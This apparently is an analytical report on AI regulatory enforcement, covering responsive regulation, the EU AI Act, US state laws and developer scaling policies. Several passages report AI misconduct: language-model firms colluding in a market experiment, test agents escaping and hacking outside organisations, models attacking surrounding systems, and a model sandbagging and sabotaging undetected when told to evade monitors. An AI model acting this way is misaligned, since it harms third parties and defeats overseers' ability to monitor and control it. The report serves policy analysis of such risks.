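Small penalties don't always backfire. Kube and Traxler (2009) ran a laboratory experiment on laws too mild to deter a selfish person. Under such a law, participants punished one another less for breaking the norm, which is a version of the day-care effect. Compliance still rose overall, and enforcement cost less. Whether a mild sanction helps may depend on how much informal pressure existed before it.

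Social pressure on a large AI company to comply comes from employees, customers, journalists and other developers, whereas in the day-care study it came from a teacher waiting to go home. Developers could come to treat New York's fine of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement as the price of being late. A developer that would have been embarrassed to miss the deadline might decide that a month's delay is worth $30,000. For a developer that cared only about money, the fine would be too small to matter but would do no harm, because there would be no embarrassment for it to replace. A study of ten day-care centres cannot show which description fits a company with thousands of employees, but a warning followed by a substantial fine avoids the problem in either case.

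### Regulators that tried to escalate

Many agencies have adopted some form of the approach Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), a systematic review, searched more than a thousand journal articles citing their book and found 24 examples where researchers had directly assessed the results. Nineteen involved a form of tit-for-tat, often with an enforcement pyramid. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight examples and worse in six. In the other ten, the outcome depended on how officials applied it, how firms experienced it and what other reforms were under way, and some of those researchers saw no difference.

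A split of eight to six is close to even, and the count gives a large, careful study the same weight as a small one. Half of the positive results included no numbers. Many studies examined a policy less than five years after it began, which may be too soon for firms to have learned how the regulator behaves. Some researchers may also have described an agency as responsive when its officials had not planned to be.

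One of the clearest successes reversed the usual order of the enforcement pyramid. Local officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu first enforced a new energy efficiency rule formally and coercively, then became more flexible and cooperative once they knew which firms were willing to comply. Firms saved more energy as a result. *Responsive regulation in practice* also cites research suggesting that where the rule of law is weak, firms may take a gentle start as a sign that they can manipulate the regulator. Evidence for adjusting penalties to a firm's behaviour therefore doesn't always support starting gently.

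Escalation can also backfire because firms tend to think a regulator is harsher than it means to be, and those that know little about the rules may see a step up the enforcement pyramid as bullying. A harsh response can make a sceptical firm more sceptical, which leads the regulator to respond even more harshly. Some regulators also pursue easy cases and avoid complicated ones where they might make a mistake.

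A more basic problem is that agencies that can escalate sanctions may not do so. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker asked businesses how the Australian competition regulator had reacted to them during investigations, and how they had reacted in turn. Nielsen and Parker found little evidence of tit-for-tat. Where it did happen, they found a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour and none that it improved their attitudes. A more conciliatory style, based on restorative justice, had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour.

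The main weakness of this study is that it relies on firms' perceptions. A company that resents an investigation may remember the regulator as unreasonable, and one that knows it broke the law may overstate how much it has changed. In related research on the same regulator, Parker and Nielsen found better compliance management and better attitudes among businesses that saw it as both strong and fair, but only a minority of businesses saw it as responsive. It is also possible that well-run companies have better experiences with regulators because they have less to hide.

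Australia's corporate regulator could use civil penalties as part of an enforcement pyramid, but *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation* (Welsh, 2009) found that it did not use them that way.

This makes the disappointing average hard to interpret. If regulators rarely escalate, a study that compares "responsive" agencies with others mostly measures the effect of the label rather than the effect of escalation. Escalation could also be rare under the AI regimes described earlier. New York's statute allows a higher penalty for a second violation, but a developer will respond to the higher penalty only if it expects the state to pursue the first violation.

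Having few developers to regulate would ease some of these difficulties. The review repeatedly found that inspectors within one agency treated firms inconsistently, and a small team handling every case would be less likely to do so. The team could also explain the ladder to each developer in advance. But the review warns that a regulator known for a soft approach may face severe criticism after an accident and suddenly turn harsh, destroying the trust it had built. Most firms in an industry of thousands will never have a serious accident, whereas a single accident in frontier AI could change how the regulator treats the whole industry.

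### Simulated firms and regulators

The first AI evidence comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), in which language models made decisions for two competing firms, repeatedly choosing how much of two products to make. Earlier research had shown that language models in this situation often divide the market, with each firm specialising in one product so that both can charge more. They do this without being told to and without being able to talk to each other.

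The researchers compared three conditions, each with 90 runs. In one, the firms simply tried to maximise profit. In another, their instructions included a written ban on collusion, with no penalty for breaking it. In the third, a computer program watched the market and applied an enforcement ladder:

- a public warning, which cost nothing;
- a fine of 35% of the firm's profit for that round, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200;
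- suspension from the market for a fixed number of rounds.

A firm making $800 in a round would lose $280 at the lowest fine and all $800 at the highest. Firms could move back to lower fines by competing properly, which earned them credits against later ones.

The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised and how much more concentrated the market became than expected under competition.

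| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban only | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforcement ladder | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ladder reduced the average score by 1.28 points compared with no rules and by 1.20 compared with the written ban. Both differences are large, at more than 1.2 standard deviations. The ban alone had no reliable effect. When both firms ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

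The experiment shows that enforcement worked much better than an unenforced rule, but not that escalation was the reason, because none of the three conditions used a fixed fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute deterrence to an expected penalty at least as large as the profit from colluding, which a fixed fine could also provide. The escalating sanctions also came with constant monitoring and a notice every round telling firms where they stood, so the experiment mixes the same three effects that field studies do.

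Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions, which doesn't look much like a pyramid either. If warnings had produced most of the compliance, fines should have been much rarer than warnings. The firms seem more likely to have been responding to the fines, some of which took an entire round's profit.

Another limitation is that the researchers scored collusion using specialisation and market concentration, two of the signs the program looked for. Firms that learned to stay under the program's limits would therefore score as less collusive, even if they had found another way to keep prices high. Total profits did fall by about 16%, which suggests that the firms lost something, though fines probably account for part of the drop.

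Even a perfect version of this experiment would be weak evidence about real companies. The program checked every firm's output and applied sanctions automatically, with the first taking effect around the fifth round on average. Real regulators learn about breaches late, argue about what happened and spend months in court. The simulated firms had no money to lose, and they could not appeal, lobby, hide their records or threaten to leave the state. A language model given a notice that it is under review may change its behaviour because the notice resembles an instruction, rather than because of the prospect of a fine.

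The 90 runs per condition all used the same three lightweight models, released in 2025, in six combinations, so they vary less than a reader might assume. The ladder reduced collusion in all six combinations. A market of two firms is closer in size to frontier AI than one of thousands of factories, but it has little else in common with frontier AI. The results are more relevant to controlling AI agents that trade or negotiate, where software can watch every action and respond at once.

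In a more recent simulation, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) modelled 40 months of interaction among a regulator, six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers, several kinds of investor, a media outlet and a body that tests models. The regulator cannot see how capable or safe a model is, so it relies on published scores, incident reports and news coverage. It escalates enforcement in steps, with waiting periods between them.

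That regulator is more realistic than the all-seeing program in the market experiment, but the study's main comparison was between AI tests with public questions and tests with private ones. Keeping the questions private narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most tests, but widened it on a few. Because this comparison varied the design of the tests, it provides no effect size for escalation. Dave and colleagues describe their simulation as a way to generate hypotheses rather than predictions.

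Researchers could use the simulation to compare escalating sanctions with a fixed penalty of the same average cost, because it lets them change one rule and leave the others alone. The result would still depend on the simulation's assumptions. For example, half of all simulated incidents are minor and 7% are critical, so the regulator can usually respond to several minor incidents before a critical one occurs, but real developers' small failures may be much harder to see.

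## How do AI laws move from questions to fines and bans?

The European Union's AI Act has many enforcement steps, from requesting documents to withdrawing a model from the market. The frontier AI laws in American states have few steps, and the highest is a fine too small to matter much to a large developer. Both approaches have been used too little to judge. The EU's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and four months later its enforcer was still asking questions.

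### What the European Commission can do

The act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies that develop them and place them on the European market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

The mildest formal power is a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents it has to keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

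The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. The text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, extends that access to the model's weights and to the level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A provider that could read those logs would learn which tests the Commission runs and could prepare its next model for them.

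The Commission can also intervene in how a provider builds or sells its model. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists measures to meet the basic duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation, to reduce a systemic risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A systemic risk comes with the most advanced models and could do damage across the EU, for example to public health or security. These measures are all "requests" under the article, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one.

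The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A higher maximum of 7% applies to practices that the act bans outright, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a vendor's guide to the penalties, notes. Some commentary wrongly applies the 7% figure to these models.

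A provider risks a fine of up to 3% for breaching a duty, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure, and the article sets no higher limit for a second offence. The Commission graduates the penalty when it chooses the actual amount, because it has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

A flat maximum makes some sense here. For most other companies under the act, the fine for misleading an authority is at most 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. If that lower limit applied to model providers too, a provider with a serious breach to hide would risk little more by lying about it.

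### Whether the steps have to come in order

The AI Office can skip most of the steps. The legal texts impose an order in only a few places.

| Power | What has to come first |
|---|---|
| Request for information | Nothing |
| Evaluation to check compliance | Information from the provider that proved insufficient |
| Evaluation to investigate a systemic risk | No information request, though the AI Office must consult a board of member states |
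| Measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No particular step, but the measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | Preliminary findings, and at least 21 days for the provider to reply |

Under Article 93, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can ask for better safeguards against a systemic risk. The article doesn't mention an evaluation as a condition for taking the model off the market, even though that is the harshest measure. A court would probably still expect good evidence for a recall, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and the provider would certainly ask why the Commission had not tried a milder measure.

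A provider can be fined for intentionally or negligently breaking a duty, even if it received no warning and refused no measure. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning evidence that looks sufficient at first sight. Developers may well contest this, because the act asked the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and an emergency ban is a major power to include in a procedural regulation.

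The emergency power also depends on a breach. If somebody discovers a jailbreak that suddenly makes a compliant provider's model dangerous, there is no breach yet, and the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead. This gap may be short in practice, because providers of the most advanced models must keep reducing systemic risks for as long as the model exists. A provider that did nothing about a known jailbreak would soon be in breach.

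The European Commission can skip steps but says it prefers not to. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) promise a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encourage companies to talk to the AI Office informally while they are still training a model. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or measures. If, during a dialogue about measures, the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks them.

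This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. It also avoids a weakness of a rigid ladder, which lets a provider count on a series of letters before the regulator takes serious action.

The Commission also sorts providers by how cooperative they are. A voluntary code of practice lists detailed measures for meeting the act's duties. For companies that sign it, the Commission will mostly check whether they follow it, and may reduce a fine for commitments they have carried out. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate and, according to the guidelines, may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

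Harrington's model instead sorts firms by their record of violations. A signature is a weaker signal than a clean record, because a company can sign the code and then follow it badly. The AI Office had no such records when it started, so the signature may have been the best information available. Giving the signature less weight would make sense as the office learns how each company behaves.

### The 10^25 presumption

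The act's sanctions have many steps, but it uses a single threshold to decide which models face the strictest duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives this threshold as 10^25 FLOPs of training compute. Above it, the act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

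A lower threshold helps determine whether the regime applies to a model at all. The Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOPs as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can also generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication, so a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOPs to train it. Providers of general-purpose models between the two thresholds mainly have duties about documentation and copyright.

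The 10^25 threshold is a notch, but it is less sharp than it looks because the guidelines accept compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers have to plan their computing in advance, so under the guidelines they are expected to estimate it before the main training run begins. Along with the notification, the provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

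The burden of proof is on the provider, which should send test scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The guidelines also strongly advise adding details such as the model's size, design and training data. To succeed, the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also looks at how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider has an easier case with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than with one at 8 × 10^25.

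In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with strong safeguards still poses a systemic risk, which its provider has to keep managing. The exemption is therefore for weak models, and a company can't get it by adding safeguards.

A provider also cannot use the procedure to delay the strict duties, because they apply while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

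Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOPs to train a model that turns out to be far weaker than the leading ones. The company could probably argue that its model is far behind more easily each year, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. An equally good model might have been at the frontier two years earlier.

The Commission can also designate a powerful model that is below the threshold. The provider must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as under review, and the Commission can amend it through a delegated act, which updates the details of a law without passing a new one.

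These corrections make the trigger less crude than a plain cutoff, but it is still essentially binary. A provider has either all of the extra duties or none, and the duties do not grow as a model's training compute rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

### The first four months

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office would assume a company was acting in good faith if it had signed the code of practice but not yet fully implemented it. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

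The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and the requests as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their stricter duties. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so this is a view from the providers' side.

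The office has also opened channels for reporting breaches that it can't see. One is for whistleblowers. Another, which the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains, is for companies that build products on somebody else's model. These companies depend on the provider's documentation, so they are well placed to notice when it is missing or wrong, but they are less likely to know if the provider skipped a safety test.

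The most serious matter so far involves AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing. During the summer, the agents reached the internet and hacked into outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

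On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these might open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) found no evidence that they had opened by 6 December. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

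So the Commission has escalated one step at a time, as it promised in its guidelines, from voluntary documents to formal requests and perhaps soon to proceedings, even though the law would have allowed it to move faster. It may also have had no grounds for emergency measures if the danger had passed by the time it learned the details.

Even so, the process is slow. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and five months later the Commission was still reading answers. If it fines either company, the decision could concern models the company replaced long before. The July regulation allows for this delay by giving the Commission five years to impose a fine. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes a formal step, such as requesting information, up to a limit of about ten years. The long deadline preserves the threat of a fine, but it doesn't make a model safer in the meantime.

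Staffing is one likely reason for caution. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, or about two for each of the roughly eighteen models that Epoch AI estimated in May to be above 10^25 FLOPs. That ratio would be generous for a tax office or a factory inspectorate, but testing a frontier model thoroughly is closer to a research project than to an inspection. The Commission can hire outside experts, so the unit's size is less of a constraint than it first appears.

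### Whether the act covers internal testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence, because the agents escaped during tests and the act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as unresolved.

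The opposing argument is that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risk, and that this duty begins long before release. Stanciuc reports that the people who spoke to Bloomberg described the possible case in roughly these terms. The Commission's guidelines support this argument. Under the guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run and includes later development, and the provider should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout. The provider must also report any serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the model copying its own weights out of the company.

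Much may depend on whether the models ever went on sale. The Commission's reading looks stronger for a model that a company was already selling or later sold. It would be strange for the law to require risk assessment from the start of training but ignore a disaster halfway through. For a prototype that never left the laboratory, the lawyers' reading of the exemption seems right, since a broader reading of the rules would leave the exemption covering very little. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

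If the lawyers are right, the number of enforcement steps makes no difference in such cases, because enforcement starts too late. The strongest sanctions also fit badly. Withdrawing a model from the market is a serious threat to a company that sells it, but has no effect on a model that runs only inside the company.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a compute threshold ten times the EU's. Their penalties are much lower than the EU's and apply only to large developers.

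| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the strictest duties | 10^25 FLOPs, which a provider can rebut | 10^26 FLOPs | 10^26 FLOPs |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Higher maximum for repeat violations | No | No | Yes |
| Shutdown or withdrawal of a model | Yes | No | No |

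New York's higher maximum for repeat violations is still far below the EU's maximum for a first offence. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, New York's limit is $3 million, or 0.03% of revenue, and the EU's is a hundred times that. A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance would probably pay more attention to one plausible European fine than to New York's whole range of fines.

The state totals could grow if a court counts each breach as a separate violation. A Californian developer that breaks five duties could owe $5 million, and one that breaks the same duty for five models might owe as much. The attorney general would have to win that argument in court, and until one tries, a developer can't be sure whether the limit is $1 million or many times that.

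California's penalties appear to be untested so far, and New York's act is not yet in force.

Neither state gives its enforcer a way to stop a dangerous model. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS describes this requirement as one of the bill's most controversial parts and found no such provision in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. With no shutdown power and a low maximum fine, the state laws lack the severe final sanction that Ayres and Braithwaite thought would make the gentler steps work.

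The laws rely instead on publicity and early notice. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Reporting a minor incident does the developer little harm, but reporting a serious one may badly damage its reputation. That damage could matter more to a large company than the fine for hiding the incident, though only if the company thinks somebody would find out.

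Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which follows the same light pattern as the other two laws but requires developers to have outside experts evaluate their models. Legislators in California and New York considered a similar requirement but removed it before their bills became law, according to CSIS. Although outside evaluation isn't a sanction, an evaluator working inside the company might notice small breaches years before an attorney general would. But if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to overlook problems in order to be hired again.

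The state laws may also not last. The Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 asked Congress for a federal law that would override them. These efforts can weaken the states' threats even if developers aren't sure they will succeed. If a company thinks the law has an even chance of disappearing before a case reaches judgment, the expected penalty falls by half.

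A federal law could also be stricter. A September 2026 bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would make penalties accumulate for each day of a breach. New York already does this for missing disclosure statements. The EU's position is less clear. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set amounts, but the sentence that grants the power to punish refers only to fines.

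A daily penalty escalates without a new decision by the enforcer at each step. At a hypothetical $100,000 a day, a developer would owe as much as New York's $3 million maximum after 30 days, and $36.5 million after a year. It would have a reason to comply every day, however long it had delayed. A daily penalty works well for an overdue report but does much less to deter a breach that lasts only an afternoon.

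## What do companies' scaling policies do when a model becomes more dangerous?

California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish but lets them choose the content, so the response to a dangerous new model depends mostly on the developer's own scaling policy. Under these policies, a developer adds safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards before they were sure a danger existed, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. But the promises to stop have weakened. Anthropic dropped the firmest one in February 2026, and a developer that breaks its own policy faces few consequences.

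### How a scaling policy works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of scaling policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published examples. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice enough help to make a biological weapon, and tests its new models for it. If a model reaches this capability threshold, the developer adds the safeguards for that level, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection against theft of the weights. In the strictest version, the developer stops until those safeguards are ready.

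The policy as a whole is graduated, because the safeguards get stronger from one level to the next. Each threshold is still a binary trigger, and it is much harder to measure than training compute. For example, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical, the company's highest level for hacking, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

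No single test measures that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company assessed its model Astra. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the flaws had appeared in its training data, so the company built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser, where it found unknown flaws, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI still had to judge whether these results covered "many" well-protected systems.

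Until October 2024, Anthropic ran tests that it had chosen in advance. Since then, its staff have had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. The change makes it harder to clear a model by running an easy test, but it leaves more to the judgement of a company that wants to release the model.

### What the three policies require

The current policies of the three best-known developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

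| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for each type of risk |
| What a level requires | The company's own planned safeguards; a stricter standard is only a recommendation | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards against misuse and theft, matched to the level |
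| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Google's own governance bodies |
| Does any step force a halt? | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Release waits for adequate safeguards |

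Of the three companies' policies, OpenAI's halt comes closest to a binary rule. But OpenAI writes the standard for Critical safeguards itself, so the halt lasts only until the company decides it has met that standard. Its framework also addresses larger disasters than California's law does, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

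Anthropic's policy has two standards for each threshold, one for itself and one for the whole industry. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to invent a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more types of use. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak the model or steal it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting the industry standard alone. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models pose similar risks, the decision needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors.

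Google's policy is the hardest to hold the company to. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, welcomes a new kind of capability level and a tighter security standard but calls the new governance section thin. Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. However, it said in Google DeepMind (2025) that it would aim to inform the authorities if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not dealt with.

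### Acting before a danger is certain

Anthropic's earlier policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025, the company activated the third level, ASL-3, for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons. It could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help. The safeguards included classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and tighter security.

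Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft by an employee. That is plausible, but Anthropic, unlike a driver with 11 penalty points, could change the rule just before it had to comply.

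OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High for hacking.

If there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer that waits for proof leaves a dangerous model without the extra safeguards one time in five, while a developer that acts on doubt adds unnecessary safeguards four times in five. Acting on doubt is clearly better when the safeguard is a filter that inconveniences some biologists. The decision is much harder when the required response is to stop training for six months, which gives the company a strong incentive to find that the model is still some way from the threshold. Ayres and Braithwaite saw the same problem in agencies whose only power was to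 withdraw a licence. Milder steps make it easier for a developer to admit that a model may be dangerous.

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's response to Astra is the most detailed public example of a developer slowing down. It followed an accident as well as a test result. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Events then moved quickly:

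- On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for hacking. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security controls.
- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company's largest planned run was still on hold.
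- On 28 August, it restarted a large run that it had paused.
- On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
- On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

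The safeguards improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol tried to attack them 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second line of defence. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage.

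OpenAI released the model only 27 days after the first public warning. The short interval could mean that the company had prepared well, since it had been strengthening its hacking safeguards since February, or that it applied an undemanding standard. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because OpenAI tested the model, specified the safeguards and judged them sufficient. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in as well as to the scaling policy's threshold, and said it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

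### The latest designations

Developers have now reached several levels that once looked distant. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, which roughly means it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting this but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough if they were really needed.

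Doubt about a model's danger does not always lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the underlying model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the experts needed to invent a new one, and it kept the biological safeguards from the previous model. In May 2025, similar uncertainty had led the company to move up a level of safeguards. The decision may make little practical difference, because the current policy does not require much more for new weapons than for known ones.

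The most important designation concerns automated AI research, because a model that speeds up AI development could bring every other danger sooner, perhaps before anyone has built the safeguards. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling of the normal rate of improvement in AI capabilities, plausibly because of automated research, with further acceleration likely to follow. If capabilities normally grow ninefold in a year on some measure, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth.

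*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR had separately reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, which put the acceleration below a factor of two, and calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

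Using forecasts is sensible because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time test scores show it. But forecasts also make the decision harder to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

Crossing the threshold did not force Anthropic to stop anything. Its plan at this level is to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, run ambitious security projects, and test its models' alignment systematically. The plan also calls for Anthropic to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed a version of that last goal, for biological and chemical weapons, on 6 October, almost three months early. These measures are useful, and missing a published deadline can embarrass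 a company, but Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

### How the promise to stop became weaker

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, contained a cutoff. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise applied regardless of what rivals did.

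Anthropic made its scaling policy more flexible in October 2024. Previously, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned this ability into a "checkpoint" that triggered only more testing, because it had decided that the original level was not dangerous enough to justify the ASL-3 standard. The company kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

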